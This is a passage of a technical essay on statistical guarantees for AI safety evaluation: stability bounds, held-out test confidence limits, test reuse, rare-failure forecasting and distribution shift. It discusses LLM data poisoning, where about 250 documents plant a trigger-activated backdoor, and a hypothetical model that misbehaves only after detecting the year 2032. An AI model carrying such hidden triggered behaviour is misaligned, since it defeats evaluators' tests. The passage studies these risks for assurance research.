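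Hardt and colleagues also made the comparison on real networks. They replaced one random training example, trained on both versions of the dataset with the same random seed, and recorded the distance between the two networks' weights every 100 updates. The networks were image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a small recurrent language model trained on 929,000 words.

The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, and the gap tended to rise and fall with the distance. On ImageNet, the weights diverged much more when the replaced example came at the start of each pass through the data than when it came at the end.

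β_rep is a maximum over every dataset, replacement and input, whereas the experiments tried only a few random replacements. The results suggest that ordinary training examples have modest effects, but they can't rule out that some unusual example has a large one. They therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that its bounds are pessimistic.

### How language models are trained

Language-model training departs from these conditions in several ways, beginning with the step sizes. Developers usually raise the step size during a short warm-up and then lower it over the rest of the run. The warm-up violates the conditions of Theorem 3.12, and the slow decline requires a large c. For example, if the step size falls from 0.0003 to zero along half a cosine wave over a million steps, with no warm-up, it stays below c/t only if c is at least about 79. With n = T = 1,000,000 and L = H = 1, the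 bound is then 0.91, compared with 0.003 for c = 1.

Some common training practices help. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which in effect lowers H. Gradient clipping caps the size of each gradient, and Hardt and colleagues treat it as a way to control L. However, clipping limits only the size of each update, and the bounds also use L to convert a distance between weights into a change in loss.

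Most developers also use an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This undermines the recursion because, once the two runs have trained on the example that differs between them, their running averages differ, and they no longer apply the same update rule even when they draw the same example. A weight with tiny gradients can also move as far as one with large gradients, so a small L no longer guarantees small updates.

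AdamW also uses momentum, so each step follows an average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. Amit Attia and Tomer Koren later found partial support for this. They constructed a convex problem on which one momentum method, using exact gradients from the whole dataset, has a β_rep that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

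Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, obtained a more favourable result for the stochastic version. They consider smooth convex losses and measure the average squared distance between the weights of two runs, without taking the worst case over datasets. Momentum with parameter ρ worsens their bound on the typical distance by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), which is about 32 at the common setting ρ = 0.9. Part of this factor merely reflects larger effective steps, since each gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps. The result removes one doubt about convex problems, but it doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

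A language model is usually pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on example answers, then trained with reinforcement learning. The examples in these stages come from different sources, so treating them as n independent draws from one D_train is inaccurate. A developer could analyse each stage separately, but the two runs would start the second stage with different weights, and non-convex training could amplify the difference.

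In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training reinforces those that score well. Replacing one prompt changes the weights, which changes the model's answers to later prompts. From then on, the runs with and without the replacement may train on different text at every step. The factor 1/n in the recursion depended on the examples differing at only a few steps, so it no longer applies.

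### A bound for post-training without gradients

Researchers can prove a bound for the last stage of training if they change how that stage works. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tuning without Peeking* with a method called BBoxER, which starts from a finished language model and proposes random changes to a small part of it. In the simplest version, it compares each changed model with the best one so far on the whole training set and records only which did better.

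Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so for a given random seed, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b final models. The probability that any of them has a misleading training score is at most 2^b times the probability for a single model. For a loss between 0 and 1,

P(|gap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·2^b·exp(−2nε²).

Labiad and colleagues trained on the 7,473 primary-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With 150 comparisons, the formula limits the gap to 8.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is a real guarantee for a model with billions of parameters, provided the problems played no part in producing the starting model. However, 8.5 points is larger than the improvements the guarantee would have to confirm. After 150 comparisons, average accuracy on the test problems rose from 77.3% to 77.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 80.0% to 82.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

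The guarantee doesn't need stability because it comes from limiting how much information about the data can reach the model. The paper does include a result close to a stability bound. If an attacker alters up to m examples, the probability that BBoxER produces a different model is at most b(2m + 1)/√(2πn). With one altered example and 150 comparisons (m = 1, b = 150), the bound is about 2.1, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 5% only with three or fewer comparisons.

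### Evidence against a small β

The fact that a theorem gives a poor bound doesn't mean that training is unstable. But some experiments put a floor under β.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who included Hardt and Recht, trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned to fit the labels perfectly. With ten equally likely labels, the error rate is 0% on the training pictures and 90% on new ones. The average gap between these error rates can't exceed β_rep, so β_rep is at least 0.9 for this training procedure.

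Uniform stability is a maximum over all training sets, so the same figure applies when the procedure trains on correct labels, where the actual gap is far smaller. A useful bound for such networks therefore has to depend on the data. In 2018 Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert developed a notion of *data-dependent stability* for stochastic gradient descent, which averages over training samples from D_train instead of taking the worst one.

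Evidence about language models comes from work on data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. At every model size, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

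This result implies a lower limit on β_rep. Suppose that replacing k training examples changes the loss on some input by Δ. Make the replacements one at a time. Each changes the loss by at most β_rep, so together they change it by at most k·β_rep, and therefore

β_rep ≥ Δ/k.

If the backdoor raises the probability of the bad behaviour on a triggered input from nearly 0 to nearly 1, Δ is close to 1. With k = 250, β_rep is at least about 0.004.

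More importantly, the floor barely changes as the dataset grows. If β_rep shrank in proportion to 1/n, as it does for regularised convex training, the number of documents an attacker needs would grow in proportion to n. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the number would have risen from 250 to nearly 11,000. The models grew along with the data, and a larger model might be less stable, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dataset size. It is still strong evidence against relying on a 1/n rate for pretraining.

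It is weaker evidence against stability bounds in general, because 0.004 is only a lower bound on β_rep. If β_rep were exactly 0.004, Feldman and Vondrak's bound on the squared gap would limit the gap to about 0.07 with 95% confidence on a large dataset, which would be quite informative, but the 2002 bound would be vacuous for any dataset of more than about 10,000 examples. An attacker also chooses the documents for their effect, and random draws from ordinary text would rarely include them, so a stability measure that averages over D_train could be much smaller.

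Memorisation can raise the floor further. Suppose a model repeats a passage that appears in only k training documents, and would almost never produce it without them. If the loss is the probability of repeating the passage, the same argument gives a β_rep of at least about 1/k. For a private detail that appears in one document, β_rep would be close to 1.

Labiad and colleagues found traces of memorisation after ordinary fine-tuning by using a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random outside one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.61 after two passes through GSM8K and 0.80 after five. After BBoxER it scored between 0.50 and 0.52. These scores show that repeated passes leave more evidence of individual examples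 in the model, but they don't measure β, because an attack can succeed by detecting a consistent but tiny difference in loss.

### Testing stability by retraining

If a developer can't prove that training is stable, they could try to measure stability by training a model many times on slightly different data. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked what such tests can establish. Their tester may run the training procedure on any datasets and examine the resulting models, but can't analyse the code.

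Kim and Barber consider uniform stability an unsuitable target because it concerns every possible dataset, so they test for a weaker property. They count a procedure as stable if removing one training example has at most probability q of changing the prediction on a new input by more than ε, where the tester chooses ε and q. They require the test to approve an unstable procedure with probability at most a, whatever the procedure and the data distribution.

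Let q* be the procedure's true probability of a large change, and let κ be roughly the number of separate full-size training sets that the available data could fill. Kim and Barber prove that the test approves a stable procedure with probability at most

a·((1 − q*)/(1 − q))^κ.

A developer who trains on all the available data has κ = 1. With a = q = 0.05, even a perfectly stable procedure then has at most a 5.3% chance of approval. A test that ignored the data and approved 5% of procedures at random would do almost as well.

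More retraining on the same data doesn't help show that a training procedure is stable. For any stable procedure, there is another that behaves identically except that it returns a corrupted model when its training data contain one particular rare example. A tester who never includes that example in the training data can't tell the two procedures apart. This construction is artificial, but the poisoning results show that a small number of unusual documents can affect a model in practice.

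Kim and Barber's proof assumes infinitely many possible data values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the proof to the finite case and adds a limit based on computing power. The formula stays the same, except that κ becomes the number of full-size training runs that the tester has the computing power to do. With a = q = 0.05, a perfectly stable procedure needs at least 57 runs to have a 90% chance of approval. Even then, one removal in 20 could change a prediction by more than ε. Lowering q to one in a thousand raises the minimum to about 2,900 runs. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model even 57 times, and each run would also need fresh data.

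These limits apply to tests that must work for every procedure. Testing is much easier at a small scale, because the available data can be split into many training sets, but the developer must then assume that the result holds for the full-size model. Luo and Barber also suggest studying procedures that are only partly opaque, such as a complex model that produces features for a simple regression. A mathematical analysis could then cover the regression.

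### Certifying a small part of the system

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes a stability bound by tracking what training could have done on altered versions of the actual dataset. The method doesn't assume convexity or known values of L and H.

The method relies on Abstract Gradient Training, which represents each weight by an interval. At every training step, the interval contains every value the weight could have if up to k training examples were different. After the last step, the intervals together contain every model training could have produced from those altered datasets. Running a test input through the network with intervals in place of weights gives lower and upper bounds on the loss. The altered examples could not change the loss on that input by more than the difference between these bounds.

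This certifies stability around one dataset, whereas the average gap depends on all the datasets that D_train might have produced. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker connect the two with a technique from differential privacy. Let U_k be a certified limit on the stability of every dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k examples, and let B be the largest value of U_k·e^(−τk) over all k. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the observed dataset,

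E[R − R_emp] ≤ B·exp(τ·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + nτ²/8).

The constant τ sets how quickly the weight of a dataset falls with distance. At the default of τ = 1/√n, the exponential factor is about 3.9 at 95% confidence for any dataset size. With 500 examples, a dataset that differs in 22 of them still has more than a third of the full weight, so the intervals have to stay narrow when dozens of examples change at once.

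In the experiments closest to a safety application, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained a classifier to label tweets from a public collection as hate speech or not. They passed the tweets through one of three language models with fixed weights, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B. They then trained a classification head, a small network with one hidden layer of 16 units, on the model's output. To compare the three models, they trained the head on 500 tweets for 100 steps. Computing bounds from 100 values of k took about two seconds.

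Across the experiments, the reported bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those from other methods with a valid proof. Tighter gradient clipping also tightened the bounds. On a toy dataset, a numerical estimate of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound repeatedly fell below the true gap, so it wasn't a valid bound. The same dataset showed a weakness of uniform stability. The input whose loss could change most determined the uniform bound, even though it was far from any real data.

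A small validation set limits how tight the certificate can be. The method uses separate validation examples to estimate the average change in loss, then adds an allowance for sampling error. With 500 validation examples and 100 values of k, the allowance and the factor of 3.9 together contribute about 0.15M to the bound, so it couldn't be lower than this even if the training examples had no effect on the head.

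A classification head like this could filter harmful messages, so the method might certify one component of a deployed system. The method covers only the training of the head and takes the language model as given. Extending it to the language model would be very difficult, because the intervals tend to widen with every layer and every training step. In an experiment on images, the bounds became looser as the head grew from one hidden layer to five. Large language models have dozens of layers and train for far more than 100 steps.

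The paper introduces the generalisation gap as the difference between performance on training data and performance "at deployment", but its theorem assumes that new inputs come from D_train. The theorem also bounds only the average gap. An appendix gives a bound for the head that the developer actually trained:

R − R_emp ≤ γ·(1 + √(2n·ln(1/δ))) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where γ is the certified limit on how much the loss on any input could change if all n training examples were different. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, the factor multiplying γ is about 56. For the bound to be below M, γ would have to be less than 2% of M. A head that met this condition would behave almost identically whatever examples it trained on, so it could have learned almost nothing from them.

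## Does a held-out safety evaluation need a stability bound?

A developer who judges a model by its loss on its training examples needs a stability bound. Most safety scores don't need one, because testers usually write or collect items that the model did not train on. If those items are also independent draws from D_eval, the tester can treat the model as fixed and ignore how the developer trained it.

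Let R be the model's failure rate on D_eval and R_test its failure rate on the m test items. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(R − R_test ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²),

so with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_test + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.012, the same as Theorem 12 gives when β = 0. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any model size and training method. It also covers yes-or-no failures, which uniform stability handles poorly. A developer with 10,000 suitable held-out items therefore doesn't need a stability bound to estimate the risk on D_eval.

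### Counting failures exactly

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for failure rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so it is loose when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If the model fails k times in m trials, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

Σ (m choose j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(m−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

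With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)^m = δ and p = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is close to ln(1/δ)/m. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% limit after m clean trials is about 3/m, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 10,000 clean trials the limit is 0.03%, about forty times smaller than Hoeffding's allowance. The 95% limit rises to about 4.7/m after one failure and 6.3/m after two.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies these limits to public safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. That may be enough for a common failure, but it can't show that a new model has halved the rate of a rare one. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass 77% of the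 time. Testing for very rare failures is impractical, since *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion clean runs.

Many published error bars use a normal approximation, R_test ± 1.96·√(R_test·(1 − R_test)/m). This interval has zero width when the model never fails, which wrongly suggests certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 items with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage can be far worse in safety tests, because their failure rates are often close to zero. With a true failure rate of 0.1% and 100 items, the model passes every item 90% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals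 because exact intervals tend to be too wide. For a certificate, though, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

### Trials that are not independent

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one version is likely to resist the others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts, m, by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. This correction is only a rough guide when failures are rare. If the test finds no failures, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, raises the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

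For benchmark scores in general, *evalci* (2026) cites work by Miller in which standard errors that accounted for repeated sampling of the same item were sometimes more than three times as large as the usual ones. This correction needs plenty of data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals were still too narrow on small tests.

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance due to the choice of items from the variance in a model's answers to the same item. With r answers to each of m items, the variance of the score is

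V_items/m + V_answers/(m·r).

Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second term. Wang found that this term is usually the larger source of noise when two models answer the same questions, so repeated sampling can make the comparison much more precise. It helps much less in estimating the failure rate on new items.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the model gave at least one answer that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single answers, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were judged more harmful than the refusal, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20 (0.24% to 1.2%).

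A score of 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials, since the upper limit on the true failure rate is 9.5% after 30 trials with no failures and 0.1% after 3,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may have been rounded. Its audit of developers' zero or near-zero results includes one from OpenAI that came from repeated runs of a single task.

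The grader is another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Differences between judges, including disagreements over particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test items doesn't remove the error from the choice of judge, so ordinary confidence intervals become more misleading as the test grows.

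### Test items that influence the model

Hoeffding's inequality also fails if the model depends on the test items. The most direct cause is contamination, when test items get into the training data. If a fifth of the items leak and the model learns to pass all of them, a true failure rate of 5% will look like 4%.

Stable training would help here. If the leaked items were random draws from D_eval, the earlier swapping argument would apply to them, and their average failure rate could be at most β_rep below the rate on fresh items. But β_rep can be close to 1 for a model that memorises single documents, so this bound may provide very little protection.

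Leakage can also happen during the test. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that internet access can introduce contamination.

Developers can also make a model depend on the test without training on it, by using the scores to choose between checkpoints or safeguards. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants on 520 prompts, and each has a true failure rate of 1%. If their results were independent, there would be a 42% chance that at least one variant had no failures. The developer might then release that variant with a false certificate that its failure rate is at most 0.57%.

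If the developer lists all K candidates before testing, they can correct the bound by replacing δ with δ/K. The limit after a clean result then rises from 0.57% to 1.5%. With 10,000 items, Hoeffding's allowance rises only from 0.012 to 0.019. But in practice, developers look at the failures, change the model and test again. Each new candidate depends on earlier results, so there is no fixed list to count.

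### Differential privacy for a reused test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much using a held-out set to choose a classifier can inflate its score on that set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. The analyst then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of an overestimate that large below 10^−146.

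Their remedy is to make the analyst's choices stable with respect to the held-out set. Bousquet and Elisseeff's kind of stability isn't enough, because several stable steps can form an unstable procedure when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Differential privacy avoids this problem. It requires that changing one record change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. When an analyst runs several private procedures in sequence, the total ε is at most the sum of their individual values. Further computation on the outputs doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. A developer can therefore retrain and patch the model freely between tests, as long as they see only differentially private answers about the held-out set.

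If all those answers together are τ-differentially private, then for any model the developer chooses on the basis of them,

P(|R − R_test| ≥ τ) ≤ 6·exp(−τ²m).

With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, τ is 0.022. Hoeffding's inequality gives a corresponding two-sided figure of 0.014 for a fixed model, so allowing for adaptivity raises the figure only modestly in this formula. The harder part is giving useful answers that are private enough.

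Dwork and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Thresholdout, which handles each query as follows:

1. It computes the model's average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

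The theorem covers K queries, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of the true value until B queries have had training averages off by more than τ/2. The number of held-out items needed grows only with the logarithm of K, so a large enough set can support a very large number of queries. A developer could compute the training averages on a public set of safety prompts instead of on training data, and keep a private set as the held-out data.

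The constants are very large, as with the newer stability bounds. For 100 queries, τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the smallest budget, B = 1, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out items. Using a fresh set of 415 items for each query would give the same accuracy with 41,500 items in total. With B = 1, Thresholdout's guarantee requires fewer items than fresh sets only after about 3,000 queries. Thresholdout worked well on the random data with 10,000 held-out items, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings used.

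### What years of reuse did to ImageNet

Researchers reused the ImageNet test images for almost a decade without any such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on 10,000 new images, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that scored highest on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose by more than half. Sampling error was at most about one point.

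The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones.

The choice of images seems to explain the drop better. Recht and colleagues asked paid annotators to judge whether each candidate image showed the intended object, then built three test sets that differed in how often annotators had agreed. All the images came from the same website and had correct labels. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original score on the set with the highest agreement and 11.8 points below it on the set with the lowest.

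This suggests that a small, unintended change in distribution can matter more than years of reuse. It doesn't rule out harm from reuse, because tuning could have lowered every model's accuracy on new images by a similar amount. Safety developers may also tune to their tests more aggressively, for example by training a model to refuse the kinds of request it failed on. Still, the ImageNet scores were much better at ranking the models than at predicting their accuracy on new images.

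### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Even a perfectly representative test can be too small. A thousand harmless answers limit the failure rate to 0.3%, which would still allow three million failures in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A query may have a p of one in a million even though every sampled answer is harmless.

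Their method extrapolates from the queries with the highest p. It converts each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and relies on a result from extreme value theory. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S = 1/N then gives the score that one query in N exceeds, which is the forecast for the worst of N queries in deployment.

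On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^−9, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−6. The factor is then two-thirds, and the forecast p for the worst query is 10^−4 among 10,000 queries, 0.2% among 100,000 and 1.7% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, generated with a language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error of the extreme-value method was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of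 these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

The method assumes that D_eval and D_dep are the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* mentions that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it, but leaves such shifts to later work. Its simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real ones can be millions of times larger.

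The forecast can fail even without a shift. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the highest value for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous in some way, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain none of that kind 90% of the time, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts. Jones and colleagues generated their artificial queries for each substance by giving the same model the same kind of instruction, so the queries were probably more uniform than real traffic.

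Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning, tested on a small model, cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

Another approach is to search for inputs that cause the failure and then correct for having oversampled them. Wu and Hilton (2025) tested this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It worked better than extrapolating from the model's output scores, and both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

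These methods estimate how rare a failure is on a stated distribution, but the same failure can become common if the distribution changes. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model never mistakes the date, its failure rate on today's inputs is zero, so a larger sample of them would not reveal the problem.

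## What does a stability bound say when the inputs change?

A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same model has a β of 0, the best possible value. That model could be Hilton's, which behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If every training and test item is dated before 2032 and every deployment item is dated 2032 or later, the model never fails on D_train or D_eval and always fails on D_dep.

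This doesn't contradict any of the stability bounds, since they limit only the risk on D_train. But it rules out a bound on deployment risk that uses only the same quantities. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, Theorem 12 limits the failure rate on D_train to about 1% in this example, while the rate in deployment is 100%.

### A filter that relies on the wrong cue

Ordinary training can go wrong in a similar way to a procedure that ignores its data. Suppose a developer trains a filter to block harmful requests. Hired testers wrote all the harmful training examples from one template, and none of the harmless examples use it. For each request, the filter receives a cue c, which is +1 if the request follows the template and −1 if not, and a content signal s, which is +1 if the content is harmful and −1 if not. Its input is x = (0.8c, 0.6s), its score is w·x, and it blocks requests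 with positive scores.

The developer trains the filter on 10,000 requests with the soft-margin objective and a penalty of λ = 0.5. Both signals match the correct label in every training example, and training gives the weights w = (0.8, 0.6). Every example then scores exactly +1 or −1, with the correct sign, so the training loss is zero. The procedure is also very stable, with β at most 0.0001. The soft-margin bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff guarantees with 95% confidence that the filter's error rate on D_train is at most 6.1%.

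Real users don't know the template. When one of them sends a harmful request, c = −1 and s = +1, so the score is −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, and the filter lets the request through. The filter misses every harmful request in deployment, although the content signal alone would have identified all of them. A held-out set written by the same testers would not have revealed the problem.

The penalty that makes training stable also favors using the cue. A filter that used only content could also reach zero training loss, but it would need a weight of 1.67 on s, which would make the penalty 2.8 times as large.

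### Where the proof breaks

The swapping proof needs a fresh item and a training example to come from the same distribution. To see how much goes wrong without this, let z″ be an item from D_dep, and let S″ be the training sample S with z_i replaced by z″. The average difference between deployment risk and empirical risk is

E[ℓ(A(S), z″) − ℓ(A(S), z_i)] = E[ℓ(A(S), z″) − ℓ(A(S″), z″)] + E[ℓ(A(S″), z″) − ℓ(A(S), z_i)].

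The first expectation on the right compares two models on the same item, so stability limits it to β_rep. The second compares two models, each on an item it trained on. If z″ came from D_train, the second expectation would be zero, because the pair (S″, z″) would have the same distribution as (S, z_i). *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) uses this kind of equality explicitly in its version of the proof. When z″ comes from D_dep, the second expectation can be as large as M. For the procedure that always returns Hilton's model, the first expectation is 0 and the second is 1.

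Greater stability doesn't help with the second expectation. If the developer adds one harmful request that lacks the template to the filter's training data, the weights barely change, and the new filter misses that request even after training on it. Only an unstable procedure, one that learns a great deal from a single example, would produce a filter that catches it.

### The worst case over inputs

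One could reasonably object that uniform stability should offer some protection on unfamiliar inputs, because its definition takes the worst case over every possible input, including those that D_train never produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the condition "deliberately stringent" for this reason.

It does, but only when comparing one model with another. As in the argument about data poisoning, replacing k training examples changes the loss on any input by at most kβ_rep. If the training sets S and S_k differ in k examples, averaging over items from any distribution D therefore gives

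|R_D(A(S)) − R_D(A(S_k))| ≤ kβ_rep.

Here D can be D_eval, D_dep or a stream of requests that an attacker designed, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about D.

Suppose the developer of a filter with the same β has to replace 50 of its 10,000 training examples because some users withdrew their data. Since β_rep is at most 0.0002, the average loss changes by at most 0.01 on any distribution. If the old filter's average loss on real traffic was 0.03, the new filter's average loss on the same traffic is at most 0.04. Its error rate is also at most 0.04, because the soft-margin loss is at least 1 whenever the filter makes a mistake. This guarantee applies to deployment only if someone has measured the old filter's loss there. If the developer has tested the old filter only on D_eval, they can bound the new filter's loss only on D_eval.

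The inequality applies to bad models as well as good ones, so a very stable training procedure needs many new examples to unlearn a bad cue. The filter that relies on the template has a loss of 1.28 on a harmful request that doesn't use it, and it blocks the request only if the loss falls below 1. To reduce the loss by at least 0.28, the developer must replace at least 0.28/0.0002 = 1,400 training examples. Solving for the weights shows that it actually takes 2,188 harmful requests without the template, more than a fifth of the training data.

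For language models the comparison is much weaker. The poisoning experiments imply a β_rep of at least about 0.004 for pretraining, and at that value kβ_rep reaches 1 when 250 documents differ. Successive versions of a model usually differ by far more documents. Under the averaged definition that Hardt and colleagues use for randomised training, the inequality also covers only failure rates averaged over many runs. Two individual runs could differ by more.

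Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker define a data-dependent stability that still takes the worst case over inputs, so it supports the same comparison on average, but only when a single training example is replaced. After one arbitrary replacement, the training set is no longer a typical draw from D_train, so the definition doesn't limit the effect of a second replacement.

### Certifying an update through the weights

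A developer can also carry a test result from one version to the next by limiting how far the weights move, whatever data caused the change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this in four steps:

1. They start with a trained model that meets a chosen requirement, such as an error rate below some limit, on a held-out sample.
2. They give each weight an interval and compute, for each held-out example, the worst result that any weights within the intervals could produce.
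3. They widen the intervals as far as they can while the average of these worst results stays within the limit.
4. After any later update, they move each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

Every model inside the intervals then meets the requirement on the held-out sample, no matter which data or training algorithm produced the update. Adding a margin for sampling error extends this to the distribution the sample came from. For example, if the average worst-case error rate on 10,000 held-out examples is 4%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5.2% with 95% confidence. This limit is valid only if the developer computes it on examples that were not used to choose the intervals.

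The guarantee covers only the original distribution. In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on English reviews and then updated it on reviews in several languages. The certificate limits how much worse the updated classifier can be on English reviews, but doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on reviews in other languages. The original model also has to pass the test, because an update that changes nothing must count as safe.

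As in other interval-based methods, the bounds loosen as networks get deeper. The intervals for a deep network's early layers may end up so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images, the updates changed only the final layer.

### Adding a term for the shift

Turning a stability bound into a bound on deployment risk requires adding a term for the difference between the two distributions. Proposition 1 of *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) gives a simple one. For a loss between 0 and M, the risks of any fixed model on distributions P and Q differ by at most M·l₁(P, Q), where l₁ is the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all z.

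The l₁ distance is twice the total variation distance, so a direct conversion gives 2M·TV. A small change to the argument removes the factor of 2. The difference in risk is

R_P(f) − R_Q(f) = Σ ℓ(f, z)·(P(z) − Q(z)).

Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting M/2 from the loss everywhere doesn't change this sum. The shifted loss lies between −M/2 and M/2, so the sum is at most (M/2)·l₁ = M·TV in size. Adding this to Theorem 12 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

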